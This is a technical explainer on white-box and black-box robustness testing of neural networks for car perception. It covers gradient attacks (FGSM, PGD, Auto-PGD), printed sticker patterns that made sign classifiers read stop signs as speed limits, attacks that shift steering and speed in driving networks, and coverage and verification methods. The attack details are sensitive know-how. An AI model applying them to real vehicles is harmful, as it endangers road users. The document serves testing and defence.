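# White-box and black-box robustness testing of neural networks for automotive perception

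## Perception networks, manipulated inputs and levels of access

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use neural networks on sensor data to read traffic signs, find pedestrians and other vehicles, follow lane markings and judge distance. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a developer sets by training the function on examples with known answers. Robustness testing means altering a network's input and checking whether the output stays correct. In a white-box test, the tester uses the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its weights and its gradients, which show how the output changes with a small change in each input value. In a black-box test, the tester uses only the network's outputs, or sometimes not even those.

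The earliest known attacks that alter a trained model's input date from 1988, and researchers demonstrated them on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently used gradients to find small changes to an input that made a classifier fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which supplies much of the vocabulary. They define an evasion attack as altering the input of a deployed network so that it errs.

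### The networks under test

A traffic sign classifier is the simplest case. It takes a small picture of one sign, cropped from the camera image, gives each class of sign a score, and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. Researchers often use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) in these tests. The dataset holds more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes, from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, according to Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They regard sign reading as especially exposed because only cameras can do it. A lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, cannot correct a misread number. An up-to-date, detailed map might, and Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list detailed maps in the equipment of several automated cars.

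An object detector takes the whole image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. It can miss an object, invent one, misplace a box or attach the wrong class. Vassilev and colleagues note that deliberately defeating a detector is harder than defeating a classifier, because the change to the input has to work across several candidate boxes of different sizes. Older results on "sign detection" need some care, because several early studies attacked general-purpose detectors trained on the COCO photo collection, which has only one class of traffic sign, the stop sign.

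Lane estimators output the position and curve of a lane line, and distance estimators output the distance to each pixel or object. Because these outputs are numbers rather than labels, the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. An error of half a metre may matter little at 80 metres but a great deal at two metres.

A lidar detector takes a point cloud, a list of points in space with the strength of each reflection, and returns three-dimensional boxes. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes an end-to-end driving model as a system that turns a sequence of sensor inputs x₀, x₁, … into a sequence of control outputs y₀, y₁, …, such as steering commands. If the model does not also produce a list of objects, a tester can only look for errors in the driving. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, such as a description of the scene or a proposed manoeuvre. Many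 different answers can be acceptable, so the tester needs a rule for telling wrong answers from unusual ones.

### From camera frame to driving decision

Suppose a car approaches a 30 km/h sign. Light from the sign passes through the lens to the image sensor, which turns it into pixel values. Software corrects these values, aligns them in time with the other sensors and may merge them with lidar or radar data. The detector then marks the sign, the classifier labels it, and the result enters a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes. The planning software uses that list to compute a path, which is then turned into commands to the throttle, steering and brakes. Gupta and Passerone divide the process up to the object list into four stages: sensing, data processing, inference and output. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security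 (BSI), also shows a shorter route, in which the network's output controls the actuators directly.

The input can change at almost every point before the network:

- **In the scene.** Stickers, dirt and shadows alter the sign itself. Gupta and Passerone report an experiment in which sunlight from a round mirror fell on a 30 km/h sign and the classifier returned 80 km/h.
- **On the lens.** Raindrops collect there, and one group of researchers placed a translucent patch on it that suppressed the detection of stop signs.
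- **In the sensor.** Many cameras read an image line by line, and flickering light can leave stripes in it that people at the roadside do not notice. *AD$^2$* also counts acoustic and electromagnetic interference among the possible causes.
- **Between sensor and software.** *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them.
- **In the pixel values.** Here the tester simply changes the numbers in a stored image.

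Much of the research manipulates the input at the last of these points because digital tests are cheap and repeatable. However, these tests leave out the effects of the lens, viewing angle, distance and lighting, which can make a change to a real sign ineffective.

How a manipulated input affects the car depends on what the system does with the network's output. Gupta and Passerone explain that when the software merges sensor data early, a change in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation, whereas software that first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data can cross-check them more easily. Tesla's cars drive with eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, so the same camera error could lead to different behaviour in the two. An error in one network's output is a component-level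 result and does not by itself demonstrate a system-level result, which is an error in what the vehicle displays or does.

### Adversarial inputs and other manipulated inputs

A manipulated input is any sensor input that differs from what the scene would normally produce, whether because of an attacker, the weather, damage or a fault. An adversarial input is a manipulated input found by a search aimed at making the network err. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes "purposefully crafted alterations" from ordinary nuisances. The NIST glossary instead defines an adversarial example as any modified input that induces misbehaviour, but the taxonomy excludes failures that occur without an adversary.

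Adversarial and natural changes to an image can look the same. Pavlitska and colleagues list attacks that imitate shadows and raindrops. A pattern of raindrops is adversarial if a search selected it because it defeats the classifier, but natural if it was left by a shower. Other attacks involve no search. BSI mentions traffic signs that an attacker projects onto a wall or shows on an electronic billboard. The classifier may label such an image correctly, but the car mistakenly treats it as a real sign.

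If a tester samples rain as it falls in a region, the share of failures estimates how often the network will fail there. An adversarial search looks for the worst case it can find, so it can show that a failure exists but not how often it would occur. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can strengthen or hide an attack, which suggests that testing only natural conditions or only attacks will miss some combinations.

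Poisoning attacks are a separate subject: there the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before the network goes into service.

A search for errors can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted search, the tester chooses the wrong output in advance, as in BSI's illustration of a stop sign that a network classifies as a 100 km/h limit. In an untargeted search, any wrong output counts as success. A targeted search is harder because fewer outputs count, but it is often more useful for judging danger. One early untargeted attack caused a detector to label a stop sign as a vase, an error that might make a car fail to stop but would not instruct it to speed up.

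### Levels of access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows, and they divide black-box attacks into those that use scores and those that use only the final decision. The last column below is inferred from who usually holds the files and interfaces, and contracts can change that.

| Level of access | What the tester sees | How the search proceeds | Who normally has it |
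|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients, often the training data | Follows the gradients towards an error | The developer, whether carmaker or supplier; an auditor who receives the files |
| Grey-box | Some of this, such as the architecture or training data, but not the weights | Imitates the network as closely as the known parts allow | A carmaker that buys in the network; an auditor with technical documents |
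| Black-box, score queries | The confidence scores for any input the tester submits | Keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct answer | A carmaker or auditor with a test interface |
| Black-box, label-only queries | The final output alone | Moves along the boundary between two outputs | An auditor with a finished unit; an outsider who can watch a car's display |
| Black-box, no queries | Nothing from the target | Uses a substitute model, or changes fixed in advance | An outsider without the car |

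A supplier may have white-box access to a network that its customer, the carmaker, can only query. An auditor's access depends on what the developer agrees to hand over. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, observed that the existing rules, including the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity and the ISO 26262 standard on functional safety, did not consider aspects specific to AI. Presumably those rules also gave auditors no clear claim to the weights. When a developer publishes a driving system with its weights, everyone has white-box access.

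Few attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks show how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary and help in judging defences. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do, and they can be efficient. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to defeat a classifier. That many queries are easy to run on a test bench but much harder for an attacker who has to drive past a sign for each one.

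Papers do not use these labels consistently. *Beyond Crash* (2026) calls a setting "graybox" when the adversary has the victim's architecture and weights, or a representative model, but cannot observe the victim's live outputs. An adversary with the victim's own weights can compute gradients, so its search is white-box. The paper's "blackbox" adversary relies on transfer, in which an adversarial input made on one network also succeeds on another. *AD$^2$* likewise rules out queries, whereas *Safety in Embodied AI* groups queries, substitute models and transfer under one black-box heading, so two "black-box" results can rest on very different amounts of information.

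Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 table lists 19 attacks on sign recognition. Eleven used white-box access and eleven used black-box access, including three that used both. All four attacks from 2022 and 2023 used only black-box access. Later work has extended restricted-access attacks to other sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe a label-only attack in which an object placed in the scene misled seven three-dimensional models.

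Access to the network is also different from access to the car's surroundings. A tester who knows all the weights can use them to compute a sticker, and then only has to print it and place it in the camera's view. Conversely, someone who can alter the camera's data inside the car may know nothing about the network that receives it.

### Measuring failures

Any classifier will fail if the tester may replace the picture entirely, so a test needs a limit. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the test allows. For an input x with correct label y, a classifier f and a change δ, an untargeted search looks for

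f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted search replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen wrong label. The bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets every value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Many papers use values from 0 to 1 instead, which makes the same budget 8/255.

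Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still handles correctly after the test has altered them within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the altered input causes the intended error. Take 200 pictures of signs, of which a classifier labels 190 correctly before any change, an ordinary accuracy of 95%. A tester runs projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box search, on those 190 with ε = 8 and finds an error for 133 of them. That leaves 57 correct pictures:

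- robust accuracy = 57 / 200 = 28.5%
- attack success rate = 133 / 190 = 70%

The two figures do not add up to 100% because they have different denominators. If the tester also counted the ten pictures that the network misclassified from the start, the success rate would rise to 143 / 200, or 71.5%, with no improvement in the search. If the aim had instead been to turn every sign into "100 km/h" and this had worked for 38 of the 190, the targeted success rate would be 20% on the same network with the same budget. These percentages are hard to interpret without the budget, the measure of size, the aim and the denominator.

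### Finding a failure and proving there is none

This search found no error for the remaining 57 pictures. If a second method causes errors on 12 of them within the same budget, the robust accuracy falls to 45 / 200, or 22.5%, although the network has not changed. For a fixed set of pictures, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and the untargeted success rate is a lower limit on the share of pictures on which an attacker could cause an error.

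Testing every possible alteration of an image is infeasible. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to eight steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, which gives 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the image (slightly fewer where values are already near 0 or 255). A search covers only a tiny fraction of these, so finding no errors does not rule them out, although a single error is enough to show that the network can fail.

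Attacks have more than once succeeded where earlier ones failed. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that two standard detectors withstood the altered stop signs proposed up to then, and concluded that such signs did not currently fool standard detectors. The same group later fooled one of the two with its own method, and the altered sign also fooled the other without modification, although on real signs the changes had to be large and visible. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that circumvented 13 published defences, and they criticise the field for testing defences against weak attacks. How strongly a failed search suggests robustness therefore depends on how hard the tester tried and what access they had. A handful of unsuccessful label-only queries is weak evidence. A long white-box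 search that fails is stronger evidence, unless the network's gradients are misleading.

Ruling out failure requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that no input in a defined set changes the output in a forbidden way. Vassilev and colleagues see the computation it requires and the size of today's networks as obstacles to wider use. The proof also applies only to inputs in that set. For example, a proof that covers changes of up to eight steps per pixel value does not cover a black sticker on a white part of the sign, which can change the pixels beneath it by more than 200 steps.

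## Gradient search with full access to the network

Training a neural network requires a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The developer keeps the example pictures fixed and adjusts the weights until the loss is small. A white-box tester does the reverse, keeping the weights θ fixed and adjusting the picture until the loss is large. For a picture x with correct label y, the test becomes an optimisation problem:

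maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. When p_y falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. In a targeted search, the tester instead minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label. The tester's aim is a wrong label, but the search uses the loss because it changes gradually and so shows which changes bring the picture closer to an error. The label is a poor guide because it stays the same under most small changes and then flips.

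The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, the list has 3,072 derivatives, and a tester without full access would have to estimate each one by trial.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient only once:

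x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative. The size of the derivative does not affect how far a value moves, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately.

A linear score shows how such small changes add up. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and sums the products. Every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 2/255, or about 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions push the score in one direction:

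0.0078 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.24

If the tester picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of

0.0078 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.004

If an image's score is 0.1 from the decision threshold, the gradient-directed change moves the score well past the threshold, whereas a random change of the same size would have to produce a shift 23 standard deviations from its mean to reach it. The directed shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values and the random shift only to its square root, so with weights of the same size, the difference between them increases at higher resolutions. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail on an adversarial input that changes no pixel by more than the noise did.

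Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on random noise gave it almost no protection against FGSM. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs with a budget of 0.25. Two networks trained on images with random noise of that size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on FGSM inputs reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Their explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) split networks into the pieces on which they are exactly linear and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above still explains why direction matters so much, but the gradient at the original picture may no longer point the right way by the end of a full-sized step.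 The tester therefore learns little if FGSM finds no error.

### Many steps, with projection and restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the derivative then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106. Clipping also keeps all values between 0 and 255.

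The loss usually has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers it, and a single run may stop at a low one. Testers therefore run PGD from several random points within the budget and count the picture as a failure of the network if any run finds an error. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no search using only gradients would do much better than PGD, although they could not exclude isolated, much higher maxima.

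### Auto-PGD and a loss that does not vanish

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can still perform poorly when the tester sets it up badly. One cause is the fixed step size. The best value differs between networks, and with most values the loss levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer does not help.

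Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. The step starts at 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, and is reviewed at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it left the step unchanged last time and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region before smaller ones refine the best candidate. The tester sets only the loss, the perturbation budget and the number of iterations.

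The other cause is cross-entropy, whose gradient almost disappears when the network is very confident. Confidence depends on the scale of the raw class scores, called logits, as well as on how close the picture is to an error. For example, a classifier that gives the correct class a logit of 10 and the next two classes 7 and 2 assigns the correct class a probability of about 0.95. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every picture's label unchanged, but the probability now differs from 1 by about e⁻³⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD makes no progress and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published classifier whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry, and dividing its logits by a constant let PGD find many more errors. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the tester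 although the network is no more robust.

They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as a replacement, where z_y is the logit of the correct class:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, its value is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −0.375. The multiplication leaves this unchanged, at −300/800. The value is positive only when the classifier makes an error.

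### Losses for detectors, distances and steering

A detector produces many candidate boxes and reports those whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so the tester has to decide which kind of error to look for.

To hide a stop sign, the tester can push the highest stop-sign confidence among all boxes covering the sign below the threshold. The search uses the highest value at every step because, if it suppressed only the box that was strongest at the start, the detector would report a neighbouring one. To invent an object, the tester needs to raise the confidence of only one box in an empty part of the image. To relabel an object, the tester keeps the box above the threshold while raising the score of the wrong class past that of the right one.

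Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks from 2018 with different aims. Song and colleagues changed the loss of an earlier sticker method so that it either hid stop signs from the detector YOLOv2 or made the detector report objects that were not there. Chen and colleagues made another detector label stop signs as persons or sports balls, classes they chose for their similar shape and size. Hiding a pedestrian could keep a car from braking, while inventing one could make it brake unnecessarily. Robust accuracy measured for one of these aims does not carry over to the others, because a detector may withstand one search and fail another.

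Distance and steering networks output numbers instead of class labels, so the tester can maximise the change in the output, |m(x + δ) − m(x)|, where m is the network, or remove the absolute value and push the output in a chosen direction. For a distance estimator, the tester might average the predicted distance over the pixels of the car ahead and push that average up, which would give the planning software too large a gap. Pushing the average down would test for needless braking. In both cases, lowering the threshold for what counts as a failure raises the success rate for the same outputs.

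### Steering and speed together: UniAda

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, applied a loss of this kind to end-to-end driving networks that output steering and acceleration. They looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that would turn the steering to the right and increase the acceleration in every frame of a video. The loss for each output is

L = (1/β) · exp(−d · (m(x + δ) − m(x)) / β)

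with β = 2, and d = +1 or −1 for the desired direction. The search minimises this loss, which approaches zero as the output moves the desired way and climbs steeply if it moves the other way. Frames whose output has already moved far contribute little to the gradient, so the search concentrates on those where it has moved least. UniAda adds up the losses over all frames and both outputs, and keeps shifting weight towards the output whose loss has fallen less.

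The test used 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames, seven from the driving simulator CARLA and seven from real roads. Two of the networks, CILRS and CILR, ran on the simulated videos, and a third, MotionTransformer, ran on the real ones. The perturbation budget was 2 out of 255 for simulated frames and 5 out of 255 for real ones, small enough that the altered frames look much like the originals. The table gives the mean change in steering and speed in the intended direction.

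| Network | FGSM, new change for each frame | Same search as UniAda, equal weights | UniAda |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 1.0°, 10.8 km/h | 22.2°, 21.9 km/h | 29.2°, 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 0.7°, 7.4 km/h | 22.6°, 17.4 km/h | 25.6°, 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 1.1°, −0.4 km/h | 3.1°, 1.1 km/h | 3.5°, 11.0 km/h |

FGSM moved the steering of CILRS by only one degree, even though its task was easier because it could tailor its change to each frame. A tester who used only FGSM would have called the steering output stable. Even the stronger searches did not reach the worst case. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the steering of CILRS alone, they obtained 23.7°, less than the 29.2° from attacking steering and speed together. The steering-only search could have chosen the pattern that the joint search found, so it must have stopped too early or in the wrong place.

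The large errors come from old networks. CILRS and CILR date from 2019, and MotionTransformer from 2022. The UniAda preprint is from 2026, but *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* published the work in 2024. MotionTransformer's smaller steering error is hard to interpret because the network takes a second input, the apparent motion between frames, which the test left unchanged. Each of UniAda's "universal" patterns covers only one short video, and the reported errors come from the same frames that the search used. All the tests ran on stored frames. In a moving car, the first wrong steering command would change what the camera records next, and these figures cannot show whether the error would then grow or correct itself.

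### Patterns that survive printing

A change computed for one stored picture rarely works on a real object. In the linear example, the shift of 0.24 depends on matching the sign of each of the 3,072 changes to its weight. If the pattern lands one pixel to the side, and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the match disappears and the shift drops to the random level of about 0.004. As a car approaches a real road sign, the sign's image grows from a few pixels to many, the viewing angle changes, and sun or shade alters the contrast. Fine detail blurs at a distance, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The tester therefore has to optimise the pattern over a range of angles, distances and lighting conditions.

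Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their way of doing this expectation over transformation. The tester defines a distribution of transformations t, for example rotations, changes of size and lighting, and camera noise, and looks for the picture x′ that maximises the average over t of

log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · difference(t(x′), t(x))

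The first term rewards the wrong label in each transformed view, the second penalises visible differences, and λ sets the balance between them. At every step the tester draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each, and averages the results. Averaging lets changes that help in most views accumulate, because those that help in one view but hurt in another tend to cancel.

In 2017, Athalye and colleagues used gradient search to make both images and solid objects that a network misclassified from many viewpoints. Across 1,000 photographs, each shown under 1,000 random transformations, the network gave the chosen wrong label to an average of 96.4% of the views. It classified a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface pattern as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball made the same way as an espresso in 59 of 100. A wider range of transformations generally required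 a larger change, so a pattern that works across more views is usually easier to notice.

Robust physical perturbations (RP2), the sticker method that Song and colleagues later adapted to detectors, is the best-known application to traffic signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, expected purely synthetic transformations to miss some physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs from different distances, at different angles and in different light. RP2 looks for the change δ that minimises

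λ‖M·δ‖ + printing penalty + average over views of J(view with M·δ, target label)

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, and the printing penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot match. A targeted search minimises J, the loss for the target label.

Eykholt and colleagues tested stop signs on two small classifiers they had built. In the laboratory test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, varying the angle and the distance from 1.5 to 12 metres. One set of black and white stickers made the classifier for US signs output "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. A set resembling graffiti did so from 10. Stickers made for the second classifier, which was trained mostly on German signs, produced "speed limit 80" from 12.

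For the drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a smartphone camera on a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign and drove towards it at up to 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. Both the laboratory and drive-by tests counted only views in which the unaltered sign had been labelled correctly. If a car took a majority vote over the frames, as the researchers thought likely, these rates would be high enough for the intended label to win.

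These are historical results on small classifier networks. The researchers cut the sign out of every image by hand before classification. When they used a rougher, partly random crop instead, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although 90% and 100% of the crops still received some wrong label. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first, and automated vehicles use detectors more often than classifiers, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The first altered stop signs had failed against detectors, and Song and colleagues later succeeded against YOLOv2 only in a stationary laboratory setting. These results do not establish whether printed patterns mislead production cars, which would have to be tested directly.

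Researchers have continued to search for stickers that fool classifiers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared several search methods in simulation and found that a multi-sticker version of RP2 was the strongest. It treats robust accuracy under simulated stickers as a lower bound on accuracy under real ones, on the grounds that printing errors and camera noise would only weaken the stickers. That is reasonable for the same stickers, but a better search could find stickers that reduce accuracy further. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the pattern to the rim of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it than over the numbers. They report success rates of up to 90% with white-box access to four sign classifiers, and they also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles.

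### Loss, steps and budget

PGD is now the routine choice, and a German audit has used it too, but its results depend heavily on the settings.

More steps and restarts nearly always lower the measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. For a classifier of small colour photographs with ε = 8, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps, and 45.8% after 20. Testing with FGSM alone can also fail to reveal that a network has no robustness against PGD, as happened with networks they trained on FGSM inputs with a large budget, which learned to handle only those inputs.

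The choice of loss can matter more than the step-size rule. Across 43 classifiers, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and a well-chosen fixed step. Replacing the fixed step with Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.0%, and also replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it to 48.5%. Doubling the number of steps while keeping an unsuitable loss would be a poor use of computing time.

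Any network looks good when the budget is small. Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because accuracy may collapse just beyond it. The digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε = 0.3, the value its developers had trained it for. Testing a range of budgets exposes such a drop. Budgets above 0.5 make no sense, because they allow the tester to turn the whole picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly except by luck. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7. That result can only reflect a weak search, and the paper had used only FGSM.

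To leave fewer of these choices to the tester, Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD under both losses with two other searches, one of which uses no gradients. They ran the combination, AutoAttack, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* reports that AutoAttack's results are within 1% of those from newer attacks for models with a meaningful level of robustness. However, AutoAttack works on class scores, and the DLR loss needs at least three. For a network that outputs a steering angle, the tester still has to vary the loss, step size and restarts by hand and report the worst result.

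## Coverage measures and formal proofs from the network's internals

Besides gradient search, white-box access allows coverage measurement and formal verification. Coverage measures count how many of the network's neurons a set of inputs has activated, to estimate how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. Formal verification calculates limits on the output for every input in a defined set, so it can rule out errors in that set, which a failed search cannot do.

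### Neuron coverage

Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. A line that has never run cannot have revealed a bug, so low coverage shows where tests are missing. A neural network has no comparable lines, because every input passes through much the same multiplications and additions. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and outputs a number. It counts as covered once at least one test input pushes that number above a threshold t:

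neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The DeepXplore tool searches for errors and raises coverage at the same time. It uses the gradients of several networks trained for the same task to find an input on which one network disagrees with the others and a previously inactive neuron becomes active. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. The tester can restrict the changes to the image so that they imitate, for example, different lighting or a partly hidden object.

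The tool's inputs reached on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs, and 33.2% higher than the same number of adversarial inputs. These figures imply that adversarial inputs, which a search had selected for causing errors, covered barely more neurons than random ones. This casts doubt on coverage as a guide to finding errors, because the difference should have been much larger if it were a good one.

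A network with only two neurons shows how this can happen. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where ReLU, a very common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the network's label is correct as long as the margin h₂ − 2h₁ is positive. The input (1, 0.5) gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5. It activates both neurons, so this one test achieves 100% coverage at a threshold of zero, and it passes with a margin of 0.5. The input (1, 0.2) activates the same two neurons, but its margin is −0.4 and the label is wrong.

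Researchers responded with finer measures. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, a set of criteria at several levels of detail. One divides each neuron's usual range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another counts values outside that range. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), DeepCover adapts decision coverage from software testing to examine how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. *RobOT* (2021) noted that most test methods for deep learning relied on neuron coverage or a variant of it. However, *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) argues that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier work that doubted whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful aim.

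Low coverage can be a useful warning, although high coverage is not evidence of robustness. If a set of sign pictures never activates a third of the neurons, the tester should find out what kind of picture activates them.

*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) measures coverage by counting kinds of error instead of neurons. Its "fault coverage" is the number of different pairs of right and wrong labels that a test has produced. A classifier with 43 sign classes has 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs. This measure distinguishes a test that found one confusion a thousand times from one that found many different confusions, but it only describes errors that the tester has already found.

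### Interval bounds

To prove that no error exists, the tester has to reason about a whole set of inputs at once. Take the two-neuron network again, with the input (1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1 for each value. Now x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bound propagation carries such ranges through the network layer by layer:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and so does h₁.
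- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and so does h₂.
- The margin h₂ − 2h₁ is therefore at least 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1.

The proof needs a lower bound above zero, so it fails. This does not mean that the network can err. The bound combines the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.1, and no input has both. Because both neurons stay active throughout the range, the margin is really

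(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁

and its lowest value is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1. The network is robust on this set, but the intervals are too coarse to prove it. They cost little more than running the network twice. In a deep network, however, each layer adds to the overestimate, and for networks trained in the ordinary way the final bounds are usually far too wide to be of use.

### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

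A tester can close the gap by cutting the input range into pieces. If x₁ is split into 0.9–1.0, 1.0–1.05 and 1.05–1.1, interval bounds give lowest margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, which completes the proof. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of every value in a 32 × 32 colour picture would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

Linear bound propagation instead keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, it works with the expression 3x₂ − x₁ and obtains the true minimum of 0.1 at once. It has to approximate only where a neuron may be active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. If the value z entering such a neuron lies between a negative l and a positive u, the method encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

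αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

This does not work for every input to the network. At (0.3, 0.7) with a budget of 0.4, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1.2 to 0.4, so h₁ may be active or inactive. Interval bounds give a lowest margin of −0.6. The upper line, h₁ ≤ 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3, raises this to −0.2, which is still negative and so does not prove robustness.

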